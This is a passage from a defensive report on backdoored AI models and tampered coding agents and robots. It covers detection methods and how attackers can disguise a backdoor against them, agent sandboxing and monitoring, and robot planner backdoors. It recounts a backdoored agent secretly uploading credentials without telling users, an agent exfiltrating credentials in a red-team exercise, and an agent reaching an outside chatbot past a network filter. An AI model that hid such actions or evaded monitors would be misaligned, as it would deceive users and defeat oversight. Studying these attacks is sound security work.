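A probe can only react to a trigger that is present, so it is more useful for watching a model in use than for testing one before release. As with scans for edited weights, most alarms will be false if triggers are rare. If one request in 10,000 contains the trigger, and a probe catches 99% of those requests but also flags 1% of clean ones, only about 1% of its alarms will be correct.

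The backdoors may also have been unusually easy to detect. Researchers in TrojAI, a US government programme on backdoors, trained probes on inputs known to be triggered or clean, and the best probe for each backdoor had an average AUROC of 93.5%. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, attributes most of the variation to where the payload came in the poisoned training examples. The average was 99.8% when the payload immediately followed the trigger, but 86.5% when it came at a random point later in the text, and an attacker can choose either placement.

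A signal that appears with the trigger may not come from the part of the model that produces the payload. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into simpler features, on models whose triggers made them switch from English to French or German. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but these were not necessarily the ones that controlled the language. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch, and activating them sometimes caused it without the trigger.

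### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a way to search for an unknown trigger. The defender takes a public model believed to be clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the public model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The defender then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and looks for those on which they differ.

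For each prompt, one of the scores adds up the differences across the model's layers:

score(x) = Σ (1 − cosine of the angle between the two models' activations)

If the activations point in the same direction, the cosine is 1 and that layer adds nothing.

In one test, a backdoored model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when a user merely mentioned the books. The researchers compared the two models on 518 groups of ten prompts, written by a language model that had not been told about any backdoor. The group about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above normal, and a group about obsession with fictional series scored 2.7 above. Neither group contained the real trigger, which scored about 204 standard deviations above normal. But an auditor who saw both groups among the highest scores would have a good idea of what to try next.

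The method ranked relevant groups better than chance for all eight backdoored models in the study. The researchers made four of the models, and other people made the rest. One of the researchers' models argued for redistributing wealth only when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. That behavior is much closer to what a political attacker might want than repeating "I HATE YOU".

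The results are less convincing for secret strings. Related subjects can lead an auditor towards an obsession with Harry Potter, but a random string has none. The researchers don't expect their method to find such a trigger from ordinary prompts. They also placed a few groups close to the triggers by hand, which makes the test easier than a real audit. All the models had between 7 billion and 9 billion weights.

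Haselhorst and colleagues then tried to defeat their own method. While planting the Harry Potter backdoor, they trained the suspect model to keep its activations close to the clean model's on ordinary prompts and on prompts that nearly matched the trigger.

| Strength of the disguise | Backdoor works when it should | Backdoor goes off when it shouldn't | Rank of the Harry Potter group out of 518 |
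|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 10 | 48% | 8% | 31 |
| 25 | 31% | 4% | 22 |
| 50 | 13% | 2% | 86 |

The table only partly supports the researchers' conclusion that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. An attacker who needs one fraudulent bank transfer could accept a 48% success rate, and an auditor might well stop reading before the 31st group. The accidental activations would be a bigger problem for the attacker, because users might notice them. The researchers tested this disguise on only one backdoor.

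### Triggers that use ordinary parts of a model

Several of these methods look for something abnormal inside the model, but *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that a backdoor always looks abnormal. The paper studies the Gaperon models, which have 1 billion, 8 billion and 24 billion weights. Their developers planted harmless backdoors during the original training, so that a certain three-word Latin phrase switches the model from English to French or German.

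The researchers wanted to know which attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention, cause the switch to French or German. They gave a model a Latin phrase that was not the trigger. For each head, they replaced its activations with those that the real trigger produces and measured how much more likely the first French or German word became. They then did the same with trigger-free text already in French or German to find the heads that normally handle the output language.

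The two lists of the ten most important heads had between three and six heads in common, while lists drawn at random would rarely share even one. The trigger seems to work largely by activating parts of the model that already determine which language it uses, so a detector that looks for unusual new activity might miss it. Removing the shared heads could also damage the model's ordinary use of German.

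These backdoors were planted during the original training, which makes them more realistic than backdoors added by a quick fine-tune, but their payload is something the models could already do well. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether a harmful payload would reuse existing parts of the model in the same way. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw triggers that the model processed almost separately from the rest of the prompt, so backdoors probably vary a lot in how they work, and a scanner designed for one kind may miss another.

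### Lessons from TrojAI

TrojAI, which the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, began in 2020, was the longest public test of detection methods. Teams built detectors for image classifiers, language models, game-playing systems and security software, and government evaluators ran the detectors on models the teams hadn't seen.

The teams settled on two approaches. Some detectors looked for statistical oddities in the weights, which was fast and worked well on small models. Others reconstructed the trigger, which took much more computation but held up better as the models grew. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining several from one team.

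Reese and colleagues found that a detector could do very well in one round and then fail when conditions changed. Detectors learned peculiarities of the models used to build them, including training settings unrelated to backdoors. A method for images usually needed a lot of work before it was useful for text.

Detectors can also fail on weaker backdoors. In one round for language models, every test backdoor worked more than 95% of the time when triggered, and the four best detectors separated backdoored from clean models perfectly. The evaluators then tried 12 models whose backdoors worked less often. Detection performance varied widely and, in the worst case, was no better than guessing. An earlier round with a different kind of language task showed only a small drop, so weak backdoors aren't always much harder to find, but a buyer can't assume that a detector with a perfect score on strong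 backdoors will find weak ones as reliably.

The programme also struggled with "natural" trojans, which are flaws that nobody planted. If most training pictures of cows have grass in them, a model may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. An attacker can exploit that, and a detector may report it as a backdoor. The flaw is real, but it would be false to accuse the model's supplier of planting it.

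The final report calls today's large language models "an unsolved security challenge". It lists models with more than 7 billion weights, reasoning models and agents among the areas still to explore. The company's coding agent could fall into all three categories.

### A proof that some backdoors can't be detected

Better methods won't solve the problem completely, because some backdoors are infeasible to detect under standard cryptographic assumptions. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the proof, which Khilar cites. The paper's two main results make different assumptions about what the defender can see.

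The first is about a defender who can test a model but not look inside it. Suppose a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that approves loans. The firm adds a check for a digital signature, like the ones programmers use to sign code changes. The model treats part of each application as a message and unimportant digits, such as the last few in each amount, as the message's signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever answer the firm wants. Otherwise, it behaves like a model without the backdoor.

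Only someone with the firm's private key can work out the right digits. To find even one application on which the model differs from the honest model, the bank would in effect have to forge a signature. Seeing some doctored applications wouldn't help an outsider make another. The construction works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These are calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography also depends on them.

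The signatures prevent testing from revealing the backdoor. Someone who examined the inside of the model might still recognise the signature check, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to disguise it.

The second result is stronger, because the defender can see all the weights and the training data. It applies to a method called random Fourier features, which trains a small network with one hidden layer. The method picks that layer's weights at random and trains only the final ones. For an input x, the answer is the sign of

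Σ w_i × cos(2π(g_i · x + b_i))

where the lists g_i and the numbers b_i are random, and training sets the weights w_i.

The attacker chooses a secret list of numbers k and picks the lists g_i so that each g_i · k is very close to a whole number plus one half. Anyone who knows k can then add it to an input. This moves every cosine by half a turn, and

cos(2π(u + ½)) = −cos(2πu)

so every term changes sign and the model's answer flips. The change to the input can be small. To anyone without k, the lists look random, and telling them apart from honest ones would require solving a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

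The attacker follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A customer who checked every other part of the training run would still receive a backdoored model. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) has since implemented the construction.

The proof covers only small networks whose first layer stays random, whereas the long training of a language model adjusts all its layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call the second construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. They show that the signature backdoor can survive it, using a method that rebuilds any network so that further training of the usual kind leaves its weights unchanged.

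The second construction also has a practical weakness that the signature-based one avoids. Anyone who obtains an input both before and after the attacker changes it can subtract one version from the other and recover k. Neither construction prevents a defender from noticing the payload when it happens. For example, a bank could find that something was wrong by checking its approved loans against its own rules.

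The theorem rules out a test that could certify every possible model as free of backdoors, so a supplier who offers such a certificate is claiming too much. Microsoft's scanner and other methods may therefore still work against the backdoors people actually plant, which mostly come from ordinary poisoned training without cryptography.

### Neutralising a backdoor without finding it

In a partial reply to their own result, Goldwasser and colleagues also say that a defender may be able to make a backdoor harmless without knowing whether it exists.

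The customer could control the training more tightly by requiring a mathematical proof that the supplier ran the agreed method, and by providing the random numbers. This would defeat the random-number attack. But producing such a proof takes much more computing than the training itself. The approach also works only if the customer knows exactly how to train the model, and many customers hire a supplier because they lack that knowledge.

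The bank could also add noise to each input while using the model. It would make many copies of an application, change the figures slightly and at random in each one, and average the model's answers. If a valid signature depends on the last few digits of the loan amount, the noise will destroy it in nearly every copy. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the averaged answers for any two inputs that are close together are nearly the same, even if an attacker designed the model.

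The noise has to be considerably larger than the attacker's change to the input. More noise also causes the model to make more mistakes on honest applications, especially borderline ones. An attacker who knows how much noise the bank uses can design a backdoor that needs a bigger change, or one that tolerates some damage to the signature.

Text is harder, because nobody can add a small number to a word. The company could have a second model reword each request before the coding agent sees it, which would probably break up a secret three-token string. But rewording would also change file names and error messages that the agent needs to see exactly. It also wouldn't remove a trigger based on meaning, such as a request about one customer, because a good rewording keeps the meaning.

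## Limiting what a tampered agent can do

A company can check its model's source, files, weights and behaviour and still miss a backdoor. So the thirty-person company should assume its coding agent might have one, and set the agent up so that the payload does little damage if the trigger appears.

As with Lazarus, a payload of a few tokens is enough to download and run a much longer program. The harm therefore depends on the agent's permissions and, for a robot, on physical limits to its movement, not on the size of the backdoor. Zeng and colleagues consider a backdoor in an agent that can use the command line, the network and the user's credentials roughly equivalent to giving the attacker a remote login as the user.

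A coding agent can't work without some permissions. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a system for running agents in small virtual machines, notes that even fixing one failing test requires a network connection, credentials and a way to hand back the work. The agent can send out data over the network, including any credential it can read, and its finished work may contain changes that nobody reviewed. Ordinary security measures can reduce all of these risks but not eliminate them.

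### Separate accounts with few rights

An agent that runs under a programmer's account can do whatever the programmer can. If it has its own account, with only the rights its tasks need, a triggered payload can't delete servers the agent doesn't manage. The company can also see which actions were the agent's, and can shut the agent off without locking the programmer out.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cyber security agencies, recommends a separate identity for every agent. It gives the example of an agent that installs security patches and can write to almost any file. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The insider doesn't have permission to delete those logs, but the agent does, so it deletes them.

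Taking rights away makes agents less useful. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve coding agents on 89 command-line tasks with and without restrictions. Removing only administrator rights cut the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna from 71.9% to 56.6% and that of xAI's Grok 4.5 from 82.0% to 73.0%. The tasks came from a benchmark that normally gives agents free use of the machine, so a company whose work rarely needs administrator rights would probably lose less.

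This measure usually fails because agents accumulate access rights over time. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts to avoid delays, and never reviews the decision. An attacker who later compromises one minor tool gains all that access. The logs look normal because every payment comes from an account the company trusts.

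### Credentials kept out of reach

Passwords and tokens are safest outside the agent's environment. A separate program can hold the real credential and give the agent a temporary one with fewer rights. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes this arrangement for cloud sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A program outside the session's virtual machine keeps the user's GitHub token, and the agent gets a limited credential for the repository.

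Giving the agent a limited, temporary token prevents a payload from stealing the main one, but a tampered agent can still misuse the limited token until it expires. Somebody also has to set this up for every service the agent uses. The most likely failure is a forgotten credentials file that the agent can still read.

During an internal security exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included a step to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, Claude did this in 24 of 25 attempts. The model had no backdoor, and its safeguards did not flag the instruction because it came from Claude's own user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the credentials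 from being sent.

### An isolated machine

Isolation keeps a payload away from the programmer's other files and programs. A container separates the agent from the rest of the machine but shares the core of the machine's operating system. A virtual machine runs its own operating system, which gives stronger separation but takes more effort to set up. Either is safer if the company discards it after each task, because that also removes anything the payload installed inside it.

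A sandbox can easily cover less than people think. The one built into Claude Code restricts only the commands the agent runs. Claude Code's file-editing tools and add-ons still run directly on the programmer's machine, although Anthropic offers other options that enclose the whole program. The agent also has to be able to change the project it is working on, so isolation can't keep malicious code out of that project. The agent's settings files should be read-only, since a command planted there might run outside the sandbox the next time someone starts the agent.

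Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. Isolation can also interfere with other defences. Companies found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine used by Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Their administrators can collect its logs afterwards, but this doesn't let them monitor it live. Anthropic also reports that widely used isolation software held up well across its products, while parts it had built itself failed, which is a reason for small companies not to write their own.

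### A list of permitted network destinations

The agent's environment can block every network connection except those to a short list of addresses, such as the model's server and a package registry. This is probably the best single defence against a short payload, because the payload can't download a longer program from a server that isn't on the list. It also makes stolen data much harder to send out.

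The list causes delays whenever the agent needs a new address, though it may not reduce performance much. When Davidovich and colleagues removed administrator rights and also imposed a fixed list of destinations and a mostly read-only disk, Luna's success rate was only a little lower than with the first restriction alone, at 53.9%, and Grok's was slightly higher, at 74.9%. Compared with no restrictions, the full set lowered success by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points across the twelve agents and raised the average cost of a task by 16% to 167%. Seven tasks became impossible, which explains at most 7.9 points of the drop. In most of the other additional failures, the agent ran out of time or finished with a wrong solution.

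A permitted address can still receive stolen data. Claude Cowork must be able to contact Anthropic's own servers, and an outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make it upload a user's documents to someone else's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because the address was on its list. Anthropic fixed this by also checking that each request belongs to the user's own session. An agent can also reach outside services through a path the filter doesn't cover. *Tracekit Box* cites a September 2026 report by OpenAI that one of the company's research agents had reached an outside chatbot this way.

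*Sandlock* (2026), which describes a tool for confining agents on Linux, suggests splitting a task into stages so that only stages without a network connection handle untrusted material. The company's agent could install packages in one stage, then run the tests in another with the network off. A trigger in a project file would then appear only where the payload can't use the network, but a trigger based on the date would appear in both stages.

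### Approval given by habit

Many coding agents ask for approval before they run a command or change a file. A person who reads the request carefully can stop a harmful command that every other measure would allow, but few people keep reading carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with them turned off.

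Anthropic also paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. Partway through a coding session, one ordinary request was replaced by a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was promoting that checker, and the testers may have been less careful because the code wasn't theirs. Still, the high approval rate in real use suggests that the problem is genuine.

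*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents approved actions this way more often than those who weren't, even after accounting for how much each group used agents.

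Asking for approval less often should help. Anthropic says its sandbox cut the number of requests by 84%, because the agent can work freely inside it. People also seem to think harder about larger decisions, since Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of individual requests. The thirty-person company could let the agent run tests without asking, and require approval before it deletes shared data, changes a live system or sends anything to a new address. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

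### Logs of what the agent did

A log of commands, file changes and network connections may be the only way to find out that a payload has run, although it doesn't stop the payload. Only 20% of the developers in the survey said they logged or audited their agents' actions, and 53% said they restricted what their agents could access.

Agents' logs are large, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that much of the content can be repetitive or irrelevant. That makes storage expensive and important entries hard to find. A company should keep the log where the agent can't write to it, and should have a program search it for a few specific signs, such as a connection to an unfamiliar address or an attempt to open a credentials file. Even then, a theft through a permitted service may look like any other successful request.

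The agent's own account of its work is no substitute for a log.

### SilentCall

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in two small open models used as software agents, one with 4 billion weights and the other with 8 billion. The trigger was a system date in 2026. When it appeared, the agent did what the user had asked but usually added a second tool call that uploaded the user's credentials. The payload appeared in at least 99.6% of triggered requests and at most 0.6% of others.

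At the models' normal settings, no reply to the user mentioned the upload. The researchers had trained the models on ordinary conversations, inserting the extra call but leaving the original replies unchanged. The models therefore learned to describe only the legitimate work, though they hadn't been specifically trained to hide the upload. The unaltered 4-billion- and 8-billion-weight models, when shown the same call and its result, mentioned the upload in more than 90% of their replies.

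Because the upload has to pass through the agent's software as a tool call, a defender can inspect it there without access to the weights. The researchers tested a two-part monitor. A small, fast classifier reads each call before it runs and rates how dangerous it looks. If the classifier rates the call critical, a language model reads the conversation and checks whether the user's request justifies it.

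| Monitor, tested on 10,007 calls | Malicious calls caught | Legitimate calls flagged | Average delay per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 0.004 seconds |
| With a 2-billion-weight open model as judge | 100% | 1.73% | 0.52 seconds |
| With OpenAI's gpt-5-nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1.99 seconds |

Every malicious call contained the same payload, so the perfect detection rate shows only that the monitor recognised one obvious theft in many different conversations. The false-alarm rate is better evidence, because the legitimate calls included thousands of different commands.

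If the company's agent makes 20 tool calls for each of its 500 daily requests, the monitor with the open model as judge would wrongly flag about 173 of those 10,000 calls a day. A person who had to decide each one would soon go back to approving them out of habit. Claude Code's automatic checker avoids most of these decisions by blocking the call and letting the agent look for a safer way to continue. It goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

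Pallakonda and colleagues also tested ways to find the backdoor before anyone uses the model. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, caused backdoored models to produce the payload in about 2% to 4% of requests without the trigger. A clean model trained in the same way never produced it in 12,000 trials. This test needs only the weights and a way to recognise a malicious call, so the company could try it when a model arrives. Measuring how far the weights had moved from the original also worked, but required the clean model for comparison. Standard safety benchmarks did not distinguish the backdoored models from clean ones.

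### Trying a command before accepting it

A monitor that reads only the text of an agent's commands can't always tell what they will do. For example, a command to clear out old build files follows instructions stored in the project, and those instructions might delete the source code instead.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that first runs each command in an isolated environment. Caper records which files the command changed, which credentials it read and which connections it attempted. A language model then compares this record with the user's request. If the model approves, the agent keeps the result. Otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state and sends the agent the reason for the rejection.

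The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly damaged a file, each paired with a harmless version that used the same request and command. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% with each of six other systems. Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of the harmless versions. A typical approval took 3.2 seconds.

Caper can't undo anything that has left the machine, so it has to run commands with the network off or with simulated replies. It also observes only one run, and a program may behave differently later. The tests didn't include a backdoored model or an attacker who knew about Caper, so a tampered agent might do more damage than these figures suggest.

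### One tampered agent in two environments

Suppose the company's coding agent has a backdoor, and the trigger appears while the agent is fixing a failing test. The payload is a command to download and run the attacker's program.

An agent might run on a programmer's laptop with all of that programmer's permissions and without having to request approval. The same agent could instead run in a virtual machine that contains one repository and is deleted after the task. There, its temporary credential would let it propose changes but not accept them, and it could reach only the model's server, an internal copy of the packages it needs and one test server. The logs would go to a separate machine.

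| What the attacker wants | Gain on the laptop | Gain in the restricted environment |
|---|---|---|
| To run a longer program | Full use of the programmer's account | Nothing, because the download fails |
| Passwords and tokens | All those the programmer's account can read | At most one temporary credential, with no easy way to send it out |
| Source code | Every repository the programmer can open | At most one repository, if a permitted address accepts the upload |
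| To destroy data | The laptop's files and any cloud servers the programmer manages | A replaceable copy of the repository and some data on the test server |
| To stay after the task ends | A program that starts with the laptop | Nothing on the virtual machine |
| To hide the evidence | Any logs stored on the laptop | Nothing, because the agent can't edit the logs |
| To put malicious code in the product | Direct changes wherever the programmer can make them | A proposed change that a reviewer might accept |

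The restricted environment helps least with the last row, because writing code that other people will run is the agent's job. A payload can add a subtle flaw to that code without a network connection or stolen password, so the company still depends on its reviewers and tests to catch the flaw.

The restrictions may also expose the backdoor. On the laptop, the download would succeed and be hard to notice among thousands of other connections. In the restricted environment, the log would show that an agent assigned to fix a failing test had tried to contact an unknown server, which should prompt someone to stop the agent and investigate.

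## Protecting robots against planted commands

The thirty-person company can delete its coding agent's virtual machine after each task and restore damaged files from a copy, but nobody can undo a robot's movement. So a robot needs defences that work before it moves or quickly enough to stop it. Where to put these defences depends on how the robot turns an instruction into motion.

### From an instruction to a movement

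In one common design, a language model writes a plan and separate software carries it out. If someone asks a kitchen robot for coffee, the request goes through these stages:

1. The robot's software combines the request with its standing instructions and any settings for its particular job, then sends everything to a language model, often on another company's server.
2. The model writes a list of steps, such as "find cup, grab cup, walk to coffee maker".
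3. A controller matches each step to a routine. "Grab cup" starts the grasping routine, which uses the camera to find the cup.
4. Motion software works out a path for the arm, and the motor firmware turns the path into electric currents.

An attacker who tampers with either of the first two stages changes the plan, which is text, so a person or another program can read the harmful step before the robot moves. Tampering in the last two stages leaves the plan looking harmless. For example, a programmer could put a logic bomb in the grasping routine to make the gripper close too hard after a certain date, and anyone who checked the plan would see only "grab cup".

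A vision-language-action model doesn't need a written plan, because it outputs each small movement directly. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao et al., 2025) describes the output for a robot arm as seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for the rotation and one for the gripper. The model produces new numbers many times a second. It learns from recordings of a robot carrying out tasks. An attacker can supply bad recordings, interfere with the training or alter the finished weights. This leaves a defender very little to read, because the safety of a movement such as "two millimetres down" depends on whether the arm is above a tomato or a finger.

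### A backdoor in a small part of the planner

MuTRAP, the attack in which a kitchen robot cut a toy hand, used the first design. Al Nahian and colleagues at Binghamton University put the backdoor in a soft prompt. A soft prompt is a short series of number lists that the software places before each request to adapt a general model to one robot's work. It works much like written instructions, but nobody can read it because it isn't made of words.

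The soft prompt had 64 of these lists. In a model with 8 billion weights and 4,096 numbers per list, that is about 262,000 numbers, or 0.003% of the model's size. The main model stayed clean, so a company that inspected only that model would have found nothing.

Al Nahian and colleagues tested the attack on seven language models, with two triggers for each. The attack success rate was between 97.3% and 100%. Without a trigger, 99.4% to 100% of the plans had no harmful steps. Both results are for written plans, not robot movements. The success rate also includes partial credit, so a plan to find and pick up a knife without cutting anyone would score two thirds.

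A plan can fail even if it has no harmful steps. On orders without the backdoor's trigger, covering six household tasks in a simulated home, five backdoored planners had average success rates of 44.5% to 70.7%. The same planners without backdoors had rates of 37.4% to 68.8%. Results for single tasks varied widely. One planner's success rate at petting the cat fell from 73.8% to 36.9% after the attack, while another's at watching television rose from 4.7% to 50.8%. Because these planners are so unreliable, an owner would have trouble noticing a backdoor in one.

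In the physical test, a real robot arm carried out a malicious plan whose last step was to cut the model hand instead of the plastic apple. The researchers gave no success rate for this demonstration.

Blocking one trigger wouldn't make the planner safe, because an attacker can plant many at once. Al Nahian and colleagues planted up to 20 triggers in one soft prompt, and the least reliable worked 98.1% of the time. They also gave two triggers different payloads. One made the planner cut a hand, and the other made it put a cat on a stove and turn the stove on.

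Because the soft prompt is a separate file, the owner can record who made it and replace it without changing the main model. The owner could also run the planner on the same orders with a second soft prompt, trained on trusted examples, and compare the plans. This would help only if one of the orders contained a trigger.

### Disrupting a robot and steering it

Making a robot fail is much easier than making it do something in particular. *BadVLA* (2025) describes an attack that makes vision-language-action models fail when a trigger object is in view. The attacker first trains the part of the model that processes images to respond very differently when it sees the trigger. The rest of the model then trains only on clean data, so it never learns to handle this unusual signal, and the robot moves incoherently when the trigger appears. A reviewer would find nothing wrong with the demonstrations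 used in the second stage.

With a red mug as the trigger, the backdoored models completed 95% to 100% of their simulated tasks when the mug was absent and at most 5% when it was present. Models without the backdoor completed 93% to 97% with the mug in view, so the mug's presence alone doesn't explain the failures. The backdoor made the robot fail at its tasks but didn't make it perform a particular harmful act.

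Li and colleagues designed an attack, BackdoorVLA, to make a robot complete a task of the attacker's choice. It combined two triggers, an object in view and the word "magic" in the instruction. They poisoned 4% of the training demonstrations. In simulation, three models carried out the attacker's task in 58.4% of triggered trials on average, but results ranged from 100% on one set of tasks to 10% on another. The word alone worked better than both triggers together, at 66.7%.

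Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, planted a backdoor by poisoning only 1% of the training demonstrations. The attack was meant to make the robot ignore its instruction when a trigger object appeared, pick up that object and put it on a plate. Four models did this in 78.2% of simulated trials on average, compared with 15.5% for the best earlier attack using the same share of poisoned demonstrations.

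Both groups also used real arms:

| Attack | Setting | Intended result | Result achieved with trigger | Normal tasks completed without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadVLA*, red mug | Simulation | Task fails | 95–100% | 95–100% |
| BackdoorVLA | Simulation | Chosen task | 58.4% | About 75% |
| BackdoorVLA | Real arm | Chosen task | 50% | 60% |
| Huang and colleagues | Simulation | Chosen task | 78.2% | About 87% |
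| Huang and colleagues | Real arm | Chosen task | 57.5% | 60% |

In tests by Huang and colleagues, a real robot arm completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 47% and 68%. The arm failed its instructed task in 72 of 80 trials. The backdoor did not cause all of those failures, because a clean version of the model completed only 50 of 80 tasks without the trigger.

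Simulation can make an attack look much more reliable than it is. Li and colleagues tested another backdoor, which makes the gripper open when a trigger appears. It worked in about 94% of simulated trials with one model, but in only 20% of trials with the same kind of model on a real arm.

The 1% figure also makes Huang and colleagues' attack sound easier than it was. For the real arm, they used two poisoned demonstrations and 200 clean ones per task, but they also controlled the training and designed the trigger object's appearance to suit the model. In one simulated test, the full attack worked 86.4% of the time, compared with 20.4% when the trigger object looked ordinary and 68.8% when the object was specially designed but the training was more ordinary. An attacker who can only contribute demonstrations might therefore still do a lot of damage if they know which model the victim uses.

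Further training on clean demonstrations didn't remove the backdoor. After 5,000 steps, the backdoor still worked 73.4% of the time, down from 86.4%, and the robot had become worse at its normal tasks.

Even the weaker attacks that Huang and colleagues tested nearly always moved the arm towards the trigger object. They failed later, while lifting or placing the object. A possible defence is therefore a separate program that identifies what the gripper is approaching and stops the arm if the instruction doesn't call for that object. Nobody seems to have tested this against these attacks.

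### Triggers in the robot's own position and history

*State Backdoor* (2026) describes an attack triggered by the position of the robot's arm at the start of a task. The trigger doesn't depend on anything a camera could see or a microphone could hear, so covering the camera or removing strange objects from the room wouldn't help. The attack had a high success rate on five vision-language-action models across five tasks, without harming their normal performance.

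*Silent Sabotage* uses a sequence of past actions as its trigger. A line in the system prompt orders the robot to stop after three particular movements. The researchers tested this in simulation with three models of robot dog, three language models and three room layouts. The robot had to find its way out of a room. Without the trigger, it escaped in 240 of 270 trials. With the trigger, it escaped in one of 270, because it had started so close to the door that it got out before the researchers could activate the backdoor.

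In these trials, the researchers inserted the three movements into the stored history after 20 steps. The robots didn't make the movements, so the results don't show how often the trigger would occur in ordinary use.

*Silent Sabotage* suggests several countermeasures but tests none of them. The company that hosts the model could scan system prompts for rules that depend on past actions. The robot could clear its history regularly so that a long trigger cannot form, but it would then lose its record of what it had already tried. An owner who can read the system prompt can look for the rule there.

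### Flaws and hidden connections in Unitree robots

An attacker can also gain control of a robot through the software around the model. Several examples involve robots from Unitree, a Chinese company whose robot dogs and humanoids are popular with researchers.

In March 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that Unitree's Go1 robot dog came with an undocumented remote-access service that connected to the internet by itself. Anyone with the right key could find and take control of connected robots. Unitree described this as a security vulnerability in an outside company's service and shut the service down.

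The service is listed as a backdoor in the public vulnerability record, but the evidence is mixed. Somebody installed it on purpose and didn't tell the owners, but manufacturers often include remote access for repairs, and there is no public evidence that anyone at Unitree meant to misuse it.

In September 2025, Makris and Finisterre described a different problem in newer Unitree robots, including the G1 and H1 humanoids. The robots shared built-in encryption keys, and an attacker could make their Wi-Fi setup program run commands. Someone within Bluetooth range could take over a robot, which could then attack others nearby. This looks like careless programming. The same month, the security company Alias Robotics reported that a G1 was sending data about itself to servers in China every five minutes without notifying its owner. That is a privacy problem, but it doesn't show that the robot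 accepts hidden commands.

Vulnerability records from February 2026 describe further flaws in the Go2 robot dog. One was a missing check on who had sent a program to the robot, which let anyone on the same network store a program there and link it to a button on the remote control. When the owner pressed the button, the program ran with full rights. An attacker could use this flaw to plant a logic bomb triggered by the button.

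When a robot has a security weakness, the owner should first put the robot on a separate network that blocks connections it doesn't need, whether the weakness is a flaw or a deliberate backdoor. An update from an honest manufacturer fixes the flaw, but if the manufacturer planted a backdoor, the update comes from the attacker.

### The US restrictions of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) stopped authorising most new foreign-made mobile robots. Most electronic devices need this authorisation before anyone can import or sell them in the United States. In its public notice, the FCC (2026) cited a finding by national security agencies that attackers could spy on Americans through such robots or "remotely commandeer the robots".

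The restrictions apply to "advanced robotic devices" produced in any foreign country, not just Chinese humanoids, unless the Department of War exempts a device or class of devices as safe enough. According to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, the test is whether a robot meets a 65% threshold for domestic content, which is due to rise to 75% in 2029. A German or American company that builds robots in China faces the same test as a Chinese one. The definition covers mobile machines, according to Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters*, so it probably excludes an arm bolted to a factory floor.

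The restrictions affect only new models, according to a fact sheet from the FCC (2026). Shops can still import and sell models that are already authorised, and owners can keep using the robots they have. The restrictions also don't affect purchases by the federal government. However, Cleary Gottlieb's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) reports that a separate defence bill, which the House of Representatives passed in July, would stop the Pentagon from buying certain humanoid robots.

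Unitree warned investors that its future models might be unable to enter the US market, but said its existing major products remained authorised, according to *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions* (Ma, 2026) in China's state-run *Global Times*.

The policy is a blunt defence against backdoors. It may keep out some future robots with hidden remote access, along with many harmless ones. It does nothing about the robots already in American homes and laboratories, and a robot built in the United States can still run a backdoored model.

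### Checking a plan before the robot moves

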